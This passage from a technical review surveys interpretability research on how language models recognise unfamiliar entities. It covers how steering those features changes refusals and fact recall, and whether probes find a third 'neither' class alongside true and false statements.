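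These features might only measure how predictable a name's tokens are. "Submarine", for example, is easy to predict after "Yellow" but not after "Turquoise". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model gave the token. The highest correlation was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. But that feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so even a large effect would produce a small correlation. If the feature were either on or off, 0.067 would mean that the tokens activating it had probabilities nearly 0.9 standard deviations higher than other tokens. Predictability could therefore explain part of what this feature does. It explains the unknown-entity features poorly, because their correlations should then be negative, but they were about zero in the Gemma models and slightly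 positive in Llama.

Researchers also disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Position* (2025), which defends them, concedes that they have done worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts, but argues that they are good at discovering new ones. Entity recognition falls between these two uses. Ferrando and colleagues used labels to select their features, and a probe trained on the same labels might separate the names just as well. But the autoencoders had learned the features without labels, which makes it less likely that the researchers imposed the distinction on the model.

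### How recognition affects refusal

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether features that separate known from unknown names also affect what the model does. They used the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer for lack of information. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities, steered at the last token of the name and the tokens after the question, and searched the answers for common refusal phrases.

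Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. It could also make the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the steered model invented an answer.

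The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model. If *d* is the direction, as a row vector of length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − W dᵀd

so that no component could write along *d*. Refusals fell sharply, which is evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the signal and later training connects it to refusal.

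However, the researchers steered the model very strongly, adding vectors about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. If the two are perpendicular, the next normalisation step shrinks the original contents to about 45% of their usual size, so the steering disturbs much more than recognition. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. The steered model declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400. At 500, within the researchers' range of 400 to 550, it began describing a professional soccer player, and above 1,000 some of the output was garbled.

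The effects on refusal were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2-billion-parameter model. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals.

### How recognition affects the recall of facts

Attention heads move information between tokens. When a Gemma 2 model recalls a fact, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For instance, one later head extracts two of Kawhi Leonard's teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors", from his name.

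Ferrando and colleagues found that the later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. To check whether steering with any feature would have the same effects, they compared each feature with ten random features at the same strength.

| Random features with a significantly weaker effect on attention | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
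|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature (raises attention) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity feature (lowers attention) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B had little effect, although the second-ranked one beat nine of the ten random features. These results are more convincing than the refusal results because the steering was much gentler, with a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. They also suggest that recognition matters for recall because later layers retrieve less from a name the model doesn't recognise.

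The features had only a slight effect on what the models reported about their own knowledge. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even an unknown one. Steering with the known-entity feature strengthened this leaning slightly, and steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model less likely to say "Yes" for entities it did know.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

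In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released the previous October. They proposed that the model declines to answer by default and that recognising a name switches this default off.

Their method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reproduces the outputs of the model's neurons, rather than a single activation, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The researchers then trace which features raise or lower which others on a single prompt. The resulting diagram describes a substitute model built from these features, so they test it by changing features in the real model.

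They compared two questions, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, Claude completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and explained that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the difference to the following circuit:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
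2. The tokens of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, features for that particular person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

For Batkin, the third step doesn't happen, so nothing switches off the default.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

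Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although comparable steering had worked in Gemma 2 2B. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The circuit has therefore been tested well on a few prompts, but nobody has measured how often Claude uses it.

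When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the Anthropic study, it declined. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question. Inhibiting them strongly made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually caused Claude to refuse. Claude seems to have invented an answer because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it didn't know a paper he had written.

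### Refusal is not every model's default

A default of this kind has to come from post-training, since a base model only continues the text. Models with different post-training could therefore have different defaults, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found evidence that they do.

Kazei wrote 784 questions, some about events after the models' training data ended and some about obscure older facts that the training data probably included. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of them, all about the later events. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that cues such as a recent year trigger refusal. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about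 later events that it did not answer correctly, which is closer to the pattern in Claude.

Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features for one that marks invented answers and found none. Qwen could still have entity-recognition features, because Kazei looked at the end of the prompt in the last layer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found theirs at the name in the middle layers. The autoencoder also captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

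The steering experiments suggest some caution about refusal rates. Kazei found a feature that promotes "As", the usual first word of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023..."). Steering with it changed the first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, but only about a third of the full responses were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal opening, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often. So this feature controls how a response begins rather than whether the model judges that it knows the answer.

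Gemma 2 2B, which had the strongest results in Ferrando and colleagues' study, completed more of its refusals. Kazei turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals by using a different direction, taken from a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. But this took a vector many times longer than the residual-stream vector. Vectors shorter than the residual-stream vector turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions of the same length. The near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues reported may also depend on strong steering.

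Unlike the Claude model that Anthropic's researchers studied, a model may recognise names well but hardly ever decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A linear probe separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in all four. Yet the 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included only two refusals and one hedged answer.

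### Is the signal really familiarity?

Invented names may have unusual spellings, and a probe could detect that instead of the model's lack of knowledge. Brzezinka therefore included real but obscure people and places, which most studies omit. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

For athletes, the probe separated the famous from the obscure with an AUROC of at least 0.998. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All the names in this comparison were real, so the oddness of invented names can't explain the result. But the probe also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91, although the models should have known almost nothing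 about either. The probe is therefore probably detecting the form of the name to some extent in the usual comparison, which includes invented names.

Brzezinka also found the difference without training a probe. If a_i is the activation of neuron *i* in one layer, then

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j² and IPR = Σ_i p_i²

The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, measures how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. It is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.001 if a thousand neurons share it equally. In the best layer of each model, the IPR separated famous from invented athletes with scores between 0.91 and 0.98. Recognition seems to change the overall pattern of activity as well as one or two features.

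Much larger models also mistake invented names for real ones. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20% of invented names. These figures come from the models' own reports, so they don't show whether the internal signal was wrong or the models failed to use it.

### Recognition in other languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes in eight languages to detect questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one language worked best on the others at layer 19, in the upper middle of the network. At that layer, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English and 79% accurate on Khmer.

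Most of this gap seems to come from a simple difference between the languages' activations. The researchers fitted a linear map from one language's activations to another's, using the same questions in both:

W = argmin ‖X_source − X_target W‖²

Each row of X_source is the activation for one question in the probe's own language, and the same row of X_target is the activation for that question in the new language. Applying W before the probe largely closed the gap.

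Detecting a false premise takes more than recognising names, because the premise can involve familiar names such as Google and ChatGPT. But Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern for questions about invented entities in five languages, which is more direct evidence that models mark unfamiliar names similarly across languages.

They also argue that models use this information too little when they answer. When a hint suggested that a question might have a false premise, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on such questions in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. This is weak support for their argument, because the hint gives the model new information. They also used the hint only on questions with false premises, so the model could have raised its score just by objecting more often.

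### A feature that predicts wrong answers

The Karpathy error shows why recognising a name isn't enough. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal closer to the question being asked, in Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model. They left out questions that the model declined and compared the activations before correct answers with those before wrong ones. They took these at the end of the prompt, where the model has read the whole question. For each feature they computed

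t = (μ_correct − μ_error) / √(σ²_correct/n_correct + σ²_error/n_error)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation over *n* answers. They then chose the feature with the most consistent difference across entity types. Players played no part in the test, because the model declined almost every question about them.

The feature that best distinguished wrong from correct answers had an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100. It is active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", and the researchers call it an "unknown" feature.

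| | Unknown-entity feature | "Unknown" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token of the name | End of the prompt |
| How the researchers selected it | Active more often on unknown than on known entities | Different average activation before wrong and correct answers |
| Ordinary text that activates it | Unfamiliar names | Undisclosed or undetermined facts |
| Evidence | Steering and removal change refusals | Predicts errors |

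The "unknown" feature could still be predicting errors largely by tracking familiarity. Models make more errors about entities they don't know, so a feature that tracked only familiarity would also score above 50. A better test would compare correct and wrong answers about equally familiar entities. With a score of 73.2, the feature also misses many errors. Unlike the entity features, it has not been tested in a steering experiment, so it may predict errors without affecting them, as some probes for answer confidence do.

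### Familiarity is not knowledge of the fact

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of error. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" is guessing, because it has no information about her. A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is also wrong, but its answer draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago.

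To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the next-word distribution changed. An error counted as associated, meaning the model had relied on the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. All other errors counted as unassociated. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly, made 1,406 associated errors and made 7,381 unassociated ones.

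They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error.

| AUROC in Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

A probe that seems to detect false answers may therefore be detecting answers that don't draw on anything the model has learned about the subject. When the model draws on a strong but misleading association, its activations look much like those behind a correct answer. The selection method exaggerates this similarity, because the researchers chose associated errors in which the model relied on the name about as much as it does in correct answers. Also, 0.65 to 0.69 is above chance, so the activations may still carry a weak signal of correctness.

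Refusal training is also less effective against associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, a slightly higher rate than for questions that led to associated errors.

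Associated errors are mostly about well-known subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects most viewed on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least viewed. Unassociated errors were more common even in the most viewed group, at 34%, so a model can have information about a subject and still guess without using it.

Brzezinka's results show the same gap across model sizes. The probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly even in the smallest model, but the number of famous athletes the models described correctly rose steeply with size. Under the more lenient marking, which required all five sampled answers to be acceptable, the count was 6, 16, 24 and 33 out of 42 as the models grew from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer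 Robert Lewandowski never won. Among the famous athletes, nothing Brzezinka tested reliably separated correct answers from wrong ones. A probe on the largest model scored 0.93, but only nine athletes in that comparison had wrong answers.

Fame alone doesn't seem to make models more likely to invent answers, though the Karpathy case might suggest that it does. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between pairs of scientists and found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one setting of a GPT model, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the errors to particular associations, such as a scientist's link with an institution or award. This fits the Obama example, where the problem is his link with Chicago. But the models had to pick one of the two names and couldn't decline, so the experiment doesn't test whether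 fame switches off a refusal.

### Why recognition cannot settle whether a statement is true

A feature recorded at the token "Jordan" cannot distinguish the true statement "Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn" from the false statement "Michael Jordan was born in Chicago". The two statements are identical up to that token, and later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the activation at "Jordan" is the same in both.

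A model may also be able to judge a claim about someone it doesn't know. If it knows nothing about Wilson Brown, it could still reject the claim that he has won 400 Olympic medals, because nobody has won that many. But familiarity can still influence a truth probe, because the activations at the end of a statement carry information about the name. For example, a probe trained on statements about invented names could learn to detect the names instead of the lack of evidence.

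Entity features are most useful alongside a truth score. If a truth probe returns 0.5 and the unknown-entity feature is active, the score is more likely to reflect missing evidence than balanced evidence. If the known-entity feature is active instead, evidence may still be missing, because the model may have information about the person but none about the fact in question.

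## Do statements a model knows nothing about form a third class beside true and false?

Linear probes can learn to separate statements about invented cities, medicines and words from both true and false statements, so in that sense these statements form a third class. But the probes may be detecting the made-up names rather than missing knowledge, because only those statements contain such names.

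Most of the evidence comes from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, in which Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. The third class contains statements that a model should have no basis for judging true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago".

### What the single-axis assumption means

A two-way truth probe has one direction, so any move away from true is a move towards false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write this assumption as

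P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K)

where φ is a statement, ¬φ is its negation and K is the knowledge the model acquired in training. They then define the three classes with two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

They call the assumption flawed, but the laws of probability require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1, and their definition of "neither" is compatible with this. If both thresholds are 0.8 and the model gives a statement and its negation 0.5 each, the probabilities sum to 1, but both fall below the thresholds, so the statement is "neither". On this reading, statements classed as "neither" could lie in the middle of the true–false axis.

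An experiment can test whether their activations do lie there or somewhere off the axis.

The definition of "neither" also includes claims with strong evidence on both sides, such as the one about the minimum wage, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only statements about things that don't exist.

### Inventing things no model has learned about

Researchers rarely have access to a model's training data, so they can't look up which facts are missing from it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names instead. They used a Markov chain, which builds a word from short groups of letters according to how often one group follows another in real names:

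T(j | i) = count(i → j) / Σ_x count(i → x)

Here T(j | i) is the probability that group *j* comes after group *i*. They generated 500 city names this way and removed any that appeared in a geographical database. They then searched the web for the rest and removed those within a letter or two of a real city's name, which left 219. They paired these at random with invented countries. They used similar methods to produce statements about medicines ("Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia") and words ("Kharter is not a synonym of a greging").

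The three datasets contain 22,655 statements, of which 6,252 are neither. About half of the statements contain "not".

### How the three-class probe works

Most truth probes use only the activation at the end of a statement, which makes them sensitive to what comes last. In one example with Llama-3-8B, a mean-difference probe scored a false statement as false at its full stop. When a follow-up question asked whether the statement was correct, the probe gave a score of 0.95 at the question mark, which means true.

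The new probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), uses the activations of every token. To train the part that recognises true statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad proceed as follows:

1. They treat each sentence as a bag of activations, one per token. A true sentence is a positive bag, which means that at least one of its tokens carries the signal. False and neither sentences are negative bags, in which no token does.
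2. They fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves as wide a gap as possible between two groups. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. A positive bag only has to reach a certain average. In a ten-token sentence with one positive token, the ideal labels are one +1 and nine −1s, so the target is −0.8.
3. They score all the tokens from the positive bags and keep the highest-scoring fraction as positive examples. A token must also belong to the part of the sentence that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They relabel all the other tokens as negative.
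4. They train an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens, ignoring which sentence each one came from.

They repeat this for the false and neither classes, which gives three classifiers that each separate one class from the rest. They put the three scores on a common scale, z_k = α_k g_k + β_k, where g_k is the score from classifier *k* and α_k and β_k are learned constants. A softmax then turns the three z_k into probabilities. This does not settle how to get a credence from those probabilities.

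### Conformal prediction sets

A softmax returns three numbers that add up to 1 even for a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore add conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. It uses a calibration set of labelled statements held back from training.

For each candidate label *y*, they compute how badly the label fits:

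s(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest probability of any other label)] / 2

They compute the same number for each calibration statement with its correct label. The candidate stays in the set if more than 10% of the calibration statements fit at least as badly, or more precisely if

(1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(y)) / (1 + number of calibration statements) > 0.1

As an invented example, suppose the probe returns 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfit scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. If 300 of 999 calibration statements score at least 0.25, 60 at least 0.75 and 50 at least 0.80, the results are 0.301, 0.061 and 0.051, so only "true" stays in the set.

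If new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The probe abstains when the set is empty or has more than one label. This separates two situations that would both score 0.5 on a two-way probe. The probe answers "neither" when it finds signs that the model lacks support for the statement, and abstains when it can't classify the activation.

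### Where two-way probes place neither statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They also applied conformal prediction to three kinds of two-way probe, which gave each statement a set of possible labels. They counted a statement as neither true nor false if its set was empty or contained both labels. When true and false statements are well separated, only statements with middling scores get such sets. So if statements that are neither true nor false lie in the middle of the axis, a two-way probe should identify them.

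The two-way probes mostly failed to identify statements that were neither true nor false. On statements about invented cities, the mean-difference probe for Gemma-2-9B labelled 66% false, 7% true and only 27% neither. For the chat version of the same model, it labelled 79% true, 19% false and 2% neither. It did better for a biomedical version of Llama-3-8B, but still labelled only 42% neither.

The verdicts switch from mostly false to mostly true between two versions of one model, which suggests that they are arbitrary. The probe's training data contained no "neither" statements, so training didn't determine which side of the boundary they would fall on. We would expect this if their activations differ from those of ordinary statements in directions the probe ignores. A confident score from a two-way probe therefore doesn't show that the model has any evidence.

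### How well three classes work

To score the probes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. The three-class probe's average scores across the 16 models were:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
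| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These scores include every test statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report higher scores that exclude the statements on which the probe abstained. Including every statement is fairer to the two-way probes, which could not abstain. Mean-difference probes tested on their own dataset scored 0.60 to 0.80 on cities, 0.48 to 0.60 on medicines and about 0.4 on words.

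Most of the improvement seems to come from the third label rather than the bags. An ordinary support vector machine with three classes did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token. When the probes had to handle every token in the sentence, sAwMIL did better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

The models' own answers were much less accurate than the probe. Given a multiple-choice question with options for "neither", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 94% of the statements about invented words "false" and almost none of them "neither". So its activations distinguish these statements from false ones even though its answers don't. Some of the "false" answers may be reasonable, because a model that knows the name of every country could conclude that no city is located in Soldovadago.

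### Are true and false opposites?

If truth lay on a single axis, the direction that picks out true statements would be the reverse of the one that picks out false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad computed the effective rank of the two directions, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. For two vectors, it is 1 if they lie on the same line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It averaged 1.73 for the ordinary three-class probe and 1.93 for sAwMIL, whose two directions are therefore closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

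Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's conclusion that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically doesn't follow, because each classifier separates its class from everything else, including "neither" statements. If true statements were at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1.73), the three groups would form an equilateral triangle, with true and false as mirror images. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements would be (1.5, −0.87), and the equivalent for false statements would be (−1.5, −0.87). The angle between these directions would be 120 degrees rather than 180, despite the symmetry between true and false.

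The effective rank is evidence that something lies off the true–false axis, which matters for the third class, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical. For sAwMIL, the extra material also includes early tokens such as "The city of", which all three classifiers learn to reject. This may explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed than those of the ordinary three-class probe.

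Separate evidence for a second axis concerns negation. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler introduced a truth-and-polarity probe that fits one direction to truth and another to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. It then fits a logistic regression to each activation's positions along these two directions. The probe can allow for the effect of "not", which misled some earlier probes, but it still has only two classes, true and false.

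### What steering shows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the truth directions affect what a model writes. They cut a statement off just before the part that settles its truth, as in "The city of Riga is in", and added or subtracted the direction at the last token. They then recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. The effect specific to the correct ending is

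β₃ = (Δ⁺_correct − Δ⁻_correct) − (Δ⁺_random − Δ⁻_random)

where + and − mark adding and subtracting. In an invented example, adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and subtracting it lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the difference for the random ending is 0.3, then β₃ is 0.5. They divided β₃ by the spread of the data that their statistical model left unexplained, took the absolute value and pooled the results.

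| Probe | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, true direction | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Truth-and-polarity | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Ordinary three-class probe, true direction | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean-difference | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The intervals for the top two probes overlap almost entirely, and one of those probes has no third class, so the steering results don't support preferring three classes to two. The figures also use absolute values, so they include cases where adding the truth direction made the correct answer less likely.

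The low score for the mean-difference probe is surprising, since Marks and Tegmark found that its direction steered the model far better than the one from logistic regression. But they measured whether the model labelled a complete statement TRUE or FALSE, whereas this experiment measures how the model completes an unfinished one. A direction could affect one task and not the other.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only with the true direction, so their results don't show whether models use the neither signal at all. The most informative experiment on the third class would be to steer with the neither direction and see whether the model becomes more likely to hedge or decline.

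### Relabelling neither statements

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else in the same 16 models. They then relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and measured how far its boundary moved. The activations stayed the same, so any movement came from the change in labels.

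They compared the invented names with names from fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". A model's training data probably mentions Bikini Bottom many times but never Staakess. As a control, they also used random activations with the same average and variance as real ones. The table gives the share of true statements whose classification by the probe changed.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
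|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional names | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The counts behind the 8.2% give 9.0%, but this doesn't affect the comparison. For words, relabelling the invented names also rotated the boundary, often until it was nearly perpendicular to the original. The new probe rejected almost half of the true statements that the old one had accepted.

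Dies and colleagues conclude that what matters is how familiar the content is. In their account, fictional statements form a coherent group of their own, while invented ones lie near the boundary of truth and disturb it when relabelled. They support this by measuring the distance between groups of activations, averaged over all dimensions:

| Average distance from true statements | Cities | Medicines | Words |
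|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional names | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

The distances suggest that the low figures for fictional names may reflect how far this group is from the others more than any stability in how the model represents truth. When a group is far from all the others, a boundary can usually shift to include it without changing much near the true and false statements.

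If true, false and neither statements formed three compact, well-separated groups, a flat boundary could separate any one group from the other two. Relabelling would then rotate the boundary but change few classifications. The large changes seen with the invented words therefore count against three such groups, at least for words.

However, part of the instability may come from the probe. In its third step, sAwMIL pools the tokens from all the positive sentences and keeps the highest-scoring ones. There were about 3,500 statements about invented words and 2,500 true ones, so most of the tokens kept could have come from the statements about invented words, and the probe would then have treated many true statements as negative examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because there were also nearly 2,500 fictional statements about words, and these caused far fewer changes.

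These results also show that "neither" covers more than one kind of statement. Invented and fictional statements both lack a truth value in the real world, yet their activations lie in very different places. A probe trained on one kind may not detect the other.

### A graded measure of belief stability

Two statements can have the same score on a truth probe even though one is more easily dislodged. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, published in September, used the three-class probe to measure this. They count a statement as believed if the probe's most likely class is true, as disbelieved if it is false, and as a matter of suspended judgement if it is neither. The stability of a belief *P* is then the share of other statements *x*, excluding disbelieved ones, for which

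Pr(P | x) > t

where the threshold *t* is the lowest probability of truth among all the model's believed statements. If the model finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, for instance, its belief that Oslo is in Norway may fail this test for that statement while its belief about Paris passes.

To estimate Pr(P | x), they joined the two statements into one sentence, "Given x, P.", and trained another three-class probe on such sentences. Each sentence has the same label as P if x is "true" or "neither", and is labeled "neither" if x is "false". The estimate is the probability the probe assigns to "true".

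In 12 chat models, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone explained 39 to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the dataset. The remaining variation was partly consistent across models. In 99% of comparisons between two models, beliefs that were unusually stable for their probability in one model tended to be so in the other. The researchers acknowledge that this could reflect something about the sentences or the probe that all the models have in common.

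Dies and colleagues also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities, asked the model whether each was true and then challenged its answer three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?". In 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable belief. The effects were small and uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 combinations. It was entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one.

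Most pairs of statements in these datasets are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's belief about which country Oslo is in, so a perfectly rational believer would have a stability close to 1. A figure of 0.71 means that placing another statement before a belief often lowers the belief's score below the threshold. This could be a real weakness in the model or only interference in the activations. A second way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked beliefs similarly but gave much higher values, close to 1, so the researchers advise against treating the absolute numbers as fixed properties of a model.

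The measure depends on the assumption that a third class exists, since it uses the probe's "neither" label to identify suspended judgement. Its success would be some evidence that the label is useful, but wouldn't show what the label detects.

### Could the probe be detecting odd names?

Every neither statement in the *Trilemma* datasets contains two invented names, while the true and false statements contain none. A classifier that detected invented names would separate the classes perfectly without any information about what the model knows. Several results bear on this objection:

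- **Spelling.** Dies and colleagues found almost the same distribution of letter pairs in true, false and invented statements, so crude differences in spelling can't explain the results. But models process tokens, not letters. "Latvia" may be a single token, whereas "Soldovadago" has to be put together from pieces that rarely occur side by side.
- **Transfer.** A probe trained on invented words also works on invented cities. This rules out a signal specific to one subject, but the same method produced the names in all three datasets, so a detector of odd names would transfer as well.
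- **Position.** In the examples that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show, the neither classifier responds at the end of the statement and ignores the invented name at the start. But training had labelled the early tokens as negative, and the end of the statement is an invented name too.
- **Fiction.** "Snozzberry" is an odd word, yet fictional statements have very different activations from invented ones. For cities, the letter patterns of fictional and real statements differ least, but the distance between their activations is greatest. This is the best evidence that familiarity matters as well as form.

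The objection is still reasonable because Brzezinka's probe could tell obscure real athletes from invented ones. The "neither" classifier could also be detecting the same thing as the unknown-entity features, only later in the sentence. If so, it would show only that the model doesn't recognise a name, not that it has no evidence about the statement.

Two kinds of statement would help to decide whether a probe detects missing evidence or unfamiliar names. The first uses familiar words but has no available evidence, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A probe that detects missing evidence should label this claim "neither", while one that detects unfamiliar names should not. The second uses invented names but has a definite truth value, such as "Staakess is either in Soldovadago or not in Soldovadago", which is true whatever the names refer to.

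### Would any third label produce a third class?

An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can learn almost any distinction that its labels mark consistently. If researchers labeled fictional statements separately, they would probably find a fourth class. So a probe's good accuracy on three labels doesn't show that the model sorts statements into three groups.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad partly address this. They kept each pair of names in only one of the training, calibration and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising pairs. The probe also worked on other subjects. The two-way probes were trained without the third label, and they classified "neither" statements erratically. This suggests that such statements don't have a stable position on the true–false axis, whatever labels another probe uses. Sparse autoencoders had also found features for unknown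 names without any labels, although those features concern names and not whole statements.

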